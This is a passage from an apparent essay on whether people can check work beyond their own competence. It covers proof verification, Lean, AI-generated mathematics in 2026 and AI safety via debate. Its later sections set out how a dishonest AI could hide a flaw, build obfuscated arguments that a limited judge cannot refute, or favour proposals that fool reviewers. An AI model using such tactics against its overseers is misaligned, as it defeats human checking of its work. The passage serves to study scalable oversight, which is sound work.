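Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the job were divided into many small tasks. He suggests that human string theorists might be just as poorly equipped to judge the work of a far more capable machine. He offers this as a concern and cites no experiment, but his doubt about the workers seems right. A small task helps only if the worker can understand it, and a question about one line of a string theory paper may require as many unfamiliar concepts as a question about the whole paper.

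The alien might be able to translate. If Vlerick is right that different minds can represent the same things in different ways, some theories we could not state in the alien's terms would have equivalents we could understand. We could then check the translated theory ourselves, much as Hardy checked Ramanujan's theorems, and it would not matter whether the alien had translated faithfully.

### Eight tasks compared

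The table applies three tests to a range of tasks: whether anyone can state what would count as a right answer, whether trained people with time and paper can check the answer in parts, and whether they can form the concepts it uses. The last column shows which placements rest on a fairly secure argument and which are still in dispute.

| Task | Explicit criterion? | Checkable in parts? | Concepts within reach? | Argued or disputed |
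|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Argued, from arithmetic |
| The shortest round trip | Yes | No known way in general | Yes | Argued, though someone may find a way |
| A long proof | Yes | Yes, if every step is on the page | Usually | Argued for complete proofs, disputed for proofs with gaps |
| A program's security | Partly | Yes for a known hole, often no for "there are no holes" | Yes | Disputed |
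| A theory that a drug or diet prevents deaths | Partly | Only the figures | Yes | Argued, by Fodor for science in general |
| A long-range policy forecast | Only if it gives dates and amounts | Mostly no | Yes | Argued, though waiting can help |
| The best fridge for a buyer | No | Only some features | Yes | Disputed |
| A theory of consciousness | No agreed one | Perhaps its predictions | McGinn says no, Dennett says yes | Disputed |

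How well a reader can check a long proof depends on what the author leaves out. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a flaw. At one point Kempe needed to swap colours in two parts of the map. Either swap was fine alone, but making both could give two neighbours the same colour. A reader who checked each swap separately would have found nothing wrong. If Kempe had written out his reasons for thinking the second swap was still safe after the first, readers could have found the false step among them.

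A causal theory can be easy to state but hard to check. Wei's example is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and would take years to test. Researchers would have to follow large numbers of people and then make the same sort of global judgement that readers of the aspirin trial had to make. The difficulty doesn't come from missing concepts, since anyone can understand the diet.

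Forecasts usually become easier to check as time passes. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years, people in the leading economies would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. His readers could not test either prediction, but we can see that he was roughly right about income and far too optimistic about working hours. A policy forecast is harder to check because it compares what will happen under a policy with what would happen without it. If a government adopts the policy, nobody will observe the alternative.

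Consciousness is the only entry where people also dispute the concepts themselves. Even people who think McGinn is wrong about the concepts have not agreed on what would count as success, and may disagree about whether a formula that predicted people's reports of their feelings would be enough.

### Is checking generally easier than doing?

Researchers in *AI alignment*, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about this because some of them hope to hand their own work to AI. That plan depends on whether people can tell if the work is any good. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) lists "Evaluation is easier than generation" among his reasons. He calls it a very general principle and says it holds for alignment research too.

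The best evidence for this view comes from ordinary work. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a large program written by an AI. People are bad at finding all the bugs, but if a second AI points out a possible bug, they can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

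*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the counterexample of programs that eventually stop. Writing one is easy, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. The post's critics reply that a customer who orders such a program doesn't need that procedure, because if she can't tell whether the one she receives will stop, she can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. One critic compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches high. She would need very precise instruments to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but she can just ask for more sand.

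This seems a good reply to the example, and a similar example from the same discussion shows why. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the result has no known fast way to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who made the number can settle this at once by providing the primes. So the difficulty of a check often depends on how much the other person is willing and able to show. But the reply assumes that the customer notices when she doesn't understand the program. Rozenblit and Keil's participants thought they understood locks until they had to explain them, and a customer who makes the same mistake about a program won't send it back.

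Wentworth mainly argues that people don't know what to look for. He believes that if he picked almost any object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. For example, he got a sore neck at his desk and realised only later that the position of his screen had made him hold his head at an awkward angle. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research done by AI to go wrong in the same way.

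He presents this as where he disagrees with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has said that "verification is easier than generation". Several commenters think he has misunderstood Christiano. One says that Christiano considers it hard to tell whether a person will be good at a job. Another points out that *easier* does not mean *easy*. A buyer may miss several flaws in a chair, but she can still tell that it is comfortable, and she could not have built a better one herself. The commenters are right about chairs, and Wentworth's examples show only that checking is often hard, not that it is harder than making the thing.

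Whether this matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. A slightly bad chair gives its user a sore neck. Wentworth replies that if an AI system needs even one property to be safe, and people can't verify that property, then they can't safely delegate the work of ensuring it, even if they can verify a hundred others. One of the more optimistic commenters counters that people will be able to detect some kinds of deception and use what they learn to prevent others. That might reduce the risk considerably, but it wouldn't justify saying that no flaw remains.

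Deliberate deception makes this worse, because the checker has to search the whole program for a weakness that someone may have hidden in one place. Leike's second AI would help, since people can usually confirm a weakness it points out. But if it reports nothing, they still have to decide whether the program is safe or the second AI has missed something.

Even without a deceiver, choosing the answers that look best can favour wrong ones. In a discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter objects that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good proposal and rejects 99% of the bad ones. If only one proposal in 1,000 is good, then out of 100,000 proposals she will accept all 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so about ten in every eleven she accepts will be bad. An AI trained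 on her decisions would learn from the bad proposals she accepted as well as the good ones.

Carlsmith's answer is more useful than either general claim because he divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a clear numerical score. Most sciences have no single score, but researchers can run experiments or check the mathematics, and he thinks they have a good record of recognising good work. He is therefore fairly optimistic about checking alignment research that relies on experiments, at least when it is no better than top human experts' work and the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. He is less confident about what he calls *conceptual research*, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people can only think about a claim and argue over it.

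His division also explains why the two sides choose different examples. A programmer can confirm Leike's bug by running the program, while Wentworth worries about work whose readers would not know what to test. Some alignment research, including overall plans for making very capable AI safe, is of the second kind. Carlsmith notes that human experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good, even though they wrote it themselves.

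## Instruments, other people and formal proof as aids to checking

The experiments and mathematics that Carlsmith relies on usually involve help. An experimenter reads instruments built by others, and a mathematician with a very long proof may hand part of it to a colleague or a computer. Vlerick argued that such aids let people know things they could not know alone. The aids also change what a checker has to judge for herself, and she can still judge wrongly.

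### Instruments

People cannot see or smell carbon monoxide, but an alarm detects it and beeps, so a householder only has to listen. Boudry and colleagues say that scientific equipment similarly translates things people cannot sense, such as ultraviolet light and gravitational waves, into a form they can.

The alarm gives the householder evidence she lacked, but she still has to decide whether it works, and in clean air a broken alarm and a working one are both silent. She can press the test button, but on many models this tests only the battery, circuit and horn, so an alarm with a worn-out sensor will pass.

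People usually test an instrument on something they can check in another way. Anyone who looked at a distant building through Galileo's telescope could walk over and check. In April 1610 Galileo showed the telescope to a group of scholars in Bologna. One of them, Martin Horky, wrote to Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, where it showed single stars as double. Horky was wrong to dismiss the moons Galileo had found around Jupiter, but he was right that success with buildings did not prove the telescope reliable for the sky. Over the following months, other astronomers saw the same moons through other telescopes, which helped confirm that the moons were real.

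Judging an instrument can require knowledge from far outside the experiment. In September 2011, physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled the 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would. The team had spent months looking for a mistake. Most physicists still expected one, because the result contradicted relativity and fitted badly with a stellar explosion that astronomers saw in 1987. Light from the explosion took about 168,000 years to reach the Earth, so neutrinos with the same advantage would have arrived about four years before it, but they arrived only a few hours before it. The comparison was not decisive, because those neutrinos had much less energy than the ones from CERN. In early 2012 the team found a loose fibre-optic cable and a faulty clock, and the effect disappeared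 once they corrected for both.

Anyone on the team could read the arrival times off a screen, but deciding whether to believe them required a global judgement. In this case, that judgement drew on evidence from a star that exploded long before anyone built the detector.

### Trusting people who know more

In his 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to believe that someone else does. He thought it was often more rational for her to defer to that person than to think the question through herself, since she would probably do it worse.

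An expert who has spent years on a subject can do all of a layperson's checking for her. He has read the documents and weighed the rival explanations he thought of. She only has to decide whether to trust him, but that may be hard if she knows too little to tell good work from bad.

"Epistemic Vigilance" (2010), by Dan Sperber and six colleagues, is about how people decide whether to believe what others tell them. Speakers can often gain by misleading others, and if listeners had believed everything they heard, listening would have stopped being worthwhile. Sperber and his colleagues therefore think that people have mental mechanisms for screening what they are told. They compare this to walking down a busy street, where people can trust each other not to collide because everyone is paying some attention.

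People can screen a speaker by asking whether he is competent and means well. In experiments the article discusses, young children heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, and then preferred to learn new words from the first. People can also screen what the speaker says by noticing whether it conflicts with what they already believe. If it does, they can reject the claim or change their minds.

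The second kind of screening works only if the listener knows something relevant. A patient will object if a doctor tells her that aspirin will mend her broken leg by tomorrow. But if he tells her that her potassium level is 6.2 and needs treatment, she probably has nothing to check that against. She has to go by his qualifications, his manner, and whether he has been right before. A fraud can imitate some of these signs, and an honest doctor who has all of them may still be wrong.

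She can ask for a second opinion. If the second doctor repeats the blood test and gets 6.2, that is good evidence. If he only reads the first doctor's notes and agrees, she learns very little, for the same reason that twelve books copied from Bell count as one source.

### What a third reviewer adds

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of the errors in a document. If they miss errors independently, the share that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

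Now suppose that 10% of the errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because all the reviewers learned from the same faulty textbook, and that each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Each must then miss one in nine of the visible errors, because 10% + (90% × 1/9) = 20%. The share that all three miss is 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

| Number of reviewers | Errors they all miss, if independent | Errors they all miss, if 10% are invisible |
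|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

The second reviewer is well worth having in both cases. But when reviewers share a blind spot, the next eight together find only about another 1% of the errors.

An outsider can reduce missed errors much more. Suppose the fourth reviewer misses half of all errors, but is as likely to spot those the other three can't see as any other error. She is a much worse reviewer than they are, but adding her cuts the share of errors that everyone misses from 10.1% to 5.1%. A fourth reviewer like the first three would cut it only to 10.0%.

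Comparing two reviewers' lists does not reveal a blind spot they share. Suppose there are 1,000 errors, 100 of which neither reviewer can see. Each reviewer finds 800, and 711 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 711 of the first one's 800, or 89%. If an editor assumes that he catches 89% of all errors, his 800 finds suggest a total of about 900. The two reviewers have found 889 between them, so she will think that only 11 remain. In fact 111 remain, because the 100 errors that neither reviewer can see are on neither list and do not affect her estimate.

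### Four colours

Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years. They also accepted a different proof, which Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880, until Julius Petersen showed 11 years later that it was incomplete. More readers would not have helped much if they had all checked Kempe's colour swaps one at a time, as he did.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four colour theorem using a strategy that went back to Kempe. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have to be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions and argued that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that if a map needing five colours contained it, some smaller map would need five colours too. This contradicts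 the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

The proof of the four-color theorem used more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could have followed all the computer's work by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of a proof. He thought mathematicians had until then always been able to go through a proof from beginning to end and see for themselves that it worked, whereas this one contained a step they believed because of an experiment run on a machine.

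Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who admire a colleague called Simon. At first Simon proves theorems the others can check. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the others accept them anyway, until "Simon says" becomes a normal way to justify a step. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

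Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had found a new way of checking a proof without changing the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had long relied on lengthy hand calculations, and had believed the results partly because they thought whoever did the sums was careful.

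Teller seems right about what a proof is, but his reply doesn't refute Tymoczko's point about the reader's reasons. Someone who follows a short proof can believe the theorem because she sees why it must be true. Someone who accepts the four-colour theorem also has to believe something about a computer and its programmers, as the neutrino team had to believe something about a cable. Her reasons aren't necessarily worse. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that they had done by hand, and they were able to repair it.

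### Oranges and referees

In 1611 Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that he had completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that they never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005 without the complete certification it had hoped for.

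These people were among the best qualified in the world, and they had read the text with great care. They understood every concept and had a standard to check against, but they ran out of time and patience, a kind of limit Fodor had called boring.

Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole proof, including the text. He expected this to take about 20 years of one person's work. His team began in 2003 and finished in 2014.

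### How a proof assistant works

Hales's team used *proof assistants*, programs in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a user first defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. She then states the theorem and gives the idea of the proof, which is that if a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m).

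Proving that last equation means rearranging four numbers in several small steps, which she can leave to an automatic routine. The routine must produce every step, including each use of the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed list of rules. In HOL Light, one of the proof assistants that Hales's team used, the kernel has ten basic rules and only about 400 lines of code.

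The routine that finds the steps may be full of bugs, or it may be an AI that guesses, but the kernel will still reject any step that doesn't follow. People have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it, but the kernel is only 400 lines long, so experts can read it. It also won't lose concentration partway through 10,000 steps, as a human checker might. An author cannot leave out a reason because it seems obvious, so Kempe would have got stuck at his second colour swap. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, which covers both the part that Appel and Haken did by computer and the part they did by hand.

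The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is what people meant. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes this in a proof assistant but mistakenly defines a prime as any number that is not divisible by 2. The proof then takes one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel will correctly accept it, because the theorem follows from that definition. Only someone who knows what a prime is and reads the definition will notice that the theorem is not Goldbach's conjecture.

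This leaves people with much less to read. A formal proof may have a million lines, but the statement and the definitions it depends on are usually far shorter. But the reader needs to understand them very well.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

Since early 2026, mathematicians have had to decide whether to believe proofs written by AI systems. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and an expert could easily spend longer than that reading one.

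Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal proof could contain problems.

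The warning proved justified within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript, on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit.

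Three withdrawals and 14 revisions make up just over 2% of the manuscripts, but that is a poor guide to how many contain errors, since nobody could have read most of them carefully in a day. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean versions. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

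Some mathematicians have used the results before they were verified. One of the manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes a number theorist who says this proof has simplified his own work. At the time, nobody had verified the proof, and he did not know whether anyone understood it. If the proof is wrong, any work he has based on it will be in the same position as the two manuscripts that depended on the sign error.

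Experts also have to judge things that proof assistants don't check, such as whether a paper credits its sources. Scientific American reported on an earlier OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages, about problems that the company said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read it found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Missing citations don't make a proof invalid, so finding them takes someone who knows the recent literature.

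### A correct theorem with a different proof

A Lean proof may establish a theorem without showing that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A user wanted to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. His proof relied on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the factorisation gives −1. He asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that his own argument was sound.

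The researchers found similar mismatches in a much more important case. On 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It published both a paper and a Lean proof. At one point the paper bounds a quantity by assuming that another can be differentiated four more times. The closest result in the Lean code assumes five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different bounds.

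Bastounis and his colleagues say that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they do not say that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative bound still has to check it herself.

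The researchers also argue that, in general, translating mathematical writing faithfully into a formal language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about all possible texts, and people may still translate a particular text well enough. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to compare one part of the paper with the code, it found the discrepancy between four and five derivatives in under four minutes. They could then confirm it by looking at the two passages.

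Outsiders have accepted another of OpenAI's results without claiming to understand the proof. OpenAI said in October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five external physicists checked that the statement in the Lean code, which has about a million lines, matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

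### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of this way of checking came later that month, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the primes are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on one particular line. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night.

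The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they had confirmed:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and got the same result.
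3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step of the proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

For the first of these, people had to read and understand the definition in Mathlib. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that every point where the zeta function is zero, other than 1 and −2, −4, −6 and so on, lies on Riemann's line. The definition excludes 1 because mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined there, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value. An expert can see that this exclusion is harmless, but a similar one that removed a point where the function really is zero could have changed the question.

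Using several checkers for the fourth item protects against a bug in any one of them. A bug in Lean's kernel could let it accept a false step, but a program that someone else wrote in another language is unlikely to have the same bug. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. But all of them checked the same statement, so if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function had been wrong, every checker would still have accepted the proof.

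There are good reasons to think the definition is right. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the statement without knowing what Alpöge's proof would look like, so nobody could have adjusted it to make his task easier. The part that people had to judge was also short enough for many of them to read.

Mathematicians are still a long way from understanding the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has posted a draft explaining some of the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved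 on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require that a solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

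## Debate between stronger parties before a limited judge

The checkers of the Riemann proof had access to all 17 million lines. Most claims don't come with a complete proof, but a checker can still question the person making the claim. Some kinds of questioning work even if she doesn't trust him at all.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

A colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him. His wife says that one is red and the other brown. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the socks or leaves them, depending on a coin he tossed out of her sight. Then he shows her the socks again and asks whether he swapped them. If she can tell them apart, she will always be right. Otherwise she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he has excellent reason to believe that the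 socks look different to her, though he still doesn't know which is red.

Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. A checker with limited powers asks a *prover* random questions. The prover may be much more powerful than the checker and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the checker, but a liar will almost certainly fail. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

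Random questions can also shorten a long calculation. Suppose a prover says that the results of the formula 2xy + 3x + y + 1 add up to 15 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The results are 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the true total is 14, but the checker wants to avoid working them all out. She asks the prover for a formula in x that adds up the results for the two values of y. The correct formula, 8x + 3, gives 3 when x is 0 and 11 when x is 1. These add up to 14, which would expose him, so he has to invent another formula, such as 9x + 3, which gives 3 and 12 and adds up to 15.

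She now picks a random number up to a million for x, say 50. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so his false formula is almost certainly wrong there too, and it gives 453 instead of 403. He then has to defend 453 as the total for the two values of y when x is 50. She asks for a formula in y. The correct one, 101y + 151, would give a total of 403, so he invents 151y + 151. She picks 7 for y and works out the original formula herself. It gives 858 and his gives 1,208, so she knows his claim is false.

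For four results, this takes more work than adding them up. But a similar formula with 100 letters would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ results to add, and she would need only 100 rounds of questions and one calculation of her own. The chance of a lie going undetected would be at most 1 in 10,000. The prover must not know her numbers beforehand, because if he knew she would choose 50, he could invent a false formula that gave the correct value at 50.

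In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that interactive proofs exist for exactly the yes-or-no questions in *PSPACE*. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result, written IP = PSPACE, covers the problem of the driver with 30 towns to visit. A powerful enough colleague could convince her that no shorter round trip exists by answering her random questions, with only a tiny chance of fooling her.

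### An opponent who knows where the lie is

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for people to judge AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

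Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024. Bob knows there are 172. The judge can tell whether a given number is prime but doesn't want to test a thousand of them. Alice has to split her count, so she says there are 97 primes in the first half of the range and 76 in the second. Bob objects to the 76, which should be 75. Alice splits that half into 38 primes up to 768 and 38 above it, and Bob objects to the second 38. At each split, the judge checks only that Alice's two counts add up to the count she split. After ten splits they are down to a single number, 1,001, which Alice has counted as a prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and awards the debate to Bob.

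If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two halves is also wrong, so Bob always has a false claim to challenge. He has none if she tells the truth from the start. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of claims, and the judge can ignore the rest. Settling the number of primes with up to 100 digits would take only about 330 splits.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali without thinking of her passport, then given up on it because she had never heard of the express service. Each debater had a reason to mention what she had overlooked.

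They proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial-length debate in which perfect play leads to the right answer. A single system that has to show the judge its evidence can help her decide only questions in NP, those whose "yes" answers have certificates. With an opponent who can keep replying, she can decide questions in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem, and she doesn't need random questions because Bob knows where to look.

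The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge is right about the last step. Nobody could count the primes with up to 100 digits, so no real Bob could tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Irving and colleagues call their mathematical results "analogies only" and say that debate with people needs to be tested by experiment. Whether it works depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

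### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with that claim. They ran debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, shows how this can happen. It is the product of two primes that nobody has been able to find. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none. She divides the numbers that might be its smaller factor into ten ranges and makes a separate claim for each, that the range contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he can't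 reliably say which. If he could, he could keep dividing the range until he found the factor, which nobody can do.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They worry more about ordinary arguments. For every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, they thought they could construct a long, flawed argument that looked like an honest one.

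Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who inspects ten steps at random has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one. Otherwise she sees ten correct steps, just as she would if the whole argument were sound. Whether or not the argument is sound, one debater says it is reliable and the other says it probably contains a mistake. A proof assistant would check all 1,000 steps, but only if somebody had formalised them first.

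One response, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), replaces the assumption of unlimited computing power with protocols in which an honest side can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form may be far too long to write down, even when the argument is short in the AI's own terms.

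### Estimating where a flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to keep the debates short without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that claim, and human judgement settles the last one.

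Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's claims about the ten ranges is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which is false either. Whichever she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, his estimate will be off by only about one point. Her reward depends on how wrong he is, so she gains little by hiding a flaw that she can't find.

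Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose her argument needs ten claims, all of them true. Bob can falsely say that one is wrong but that he doesn't know which, and his estimate for each claim will again be off by only ten points. Alice knows that he is wrong about the conclusion, but she can show only a small error in his estimate for any one claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on its conclusion. In their example, two-thirds of published studies support a drug, so the claim that most studies support it survives unless a quarter of the favourable ones are flawed. They measure stability with a number ρ, which limits how many times more likely the conclusion is to fail than any one of its parts. It is 4 for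 the drug, and would be 10 for an argument that needs all ten of its steps. The number of debates required to train the systems grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that factor is 64 for the drug and 1,000 for the ten-step argument.

An honest Alice must also know the answer to every smaller claim. An honest Bob needs neither condition. With computing power comparable to Alice's, he can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw. So the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. Its guarantees hold only on average, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate.

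That is a real improvement for conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. It does much less for a mathematical proof, which can fail because of one bad step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to Lean. An earlier version of their own main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and fixed before becoming co-authors. The authors also thank Lean in the acknowledgements for not accepting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

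### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard questions about long passages they had not read in full, along with arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate, although selected extracts from the passage did. A follow-up that let each side reply to the other also found no benefit.

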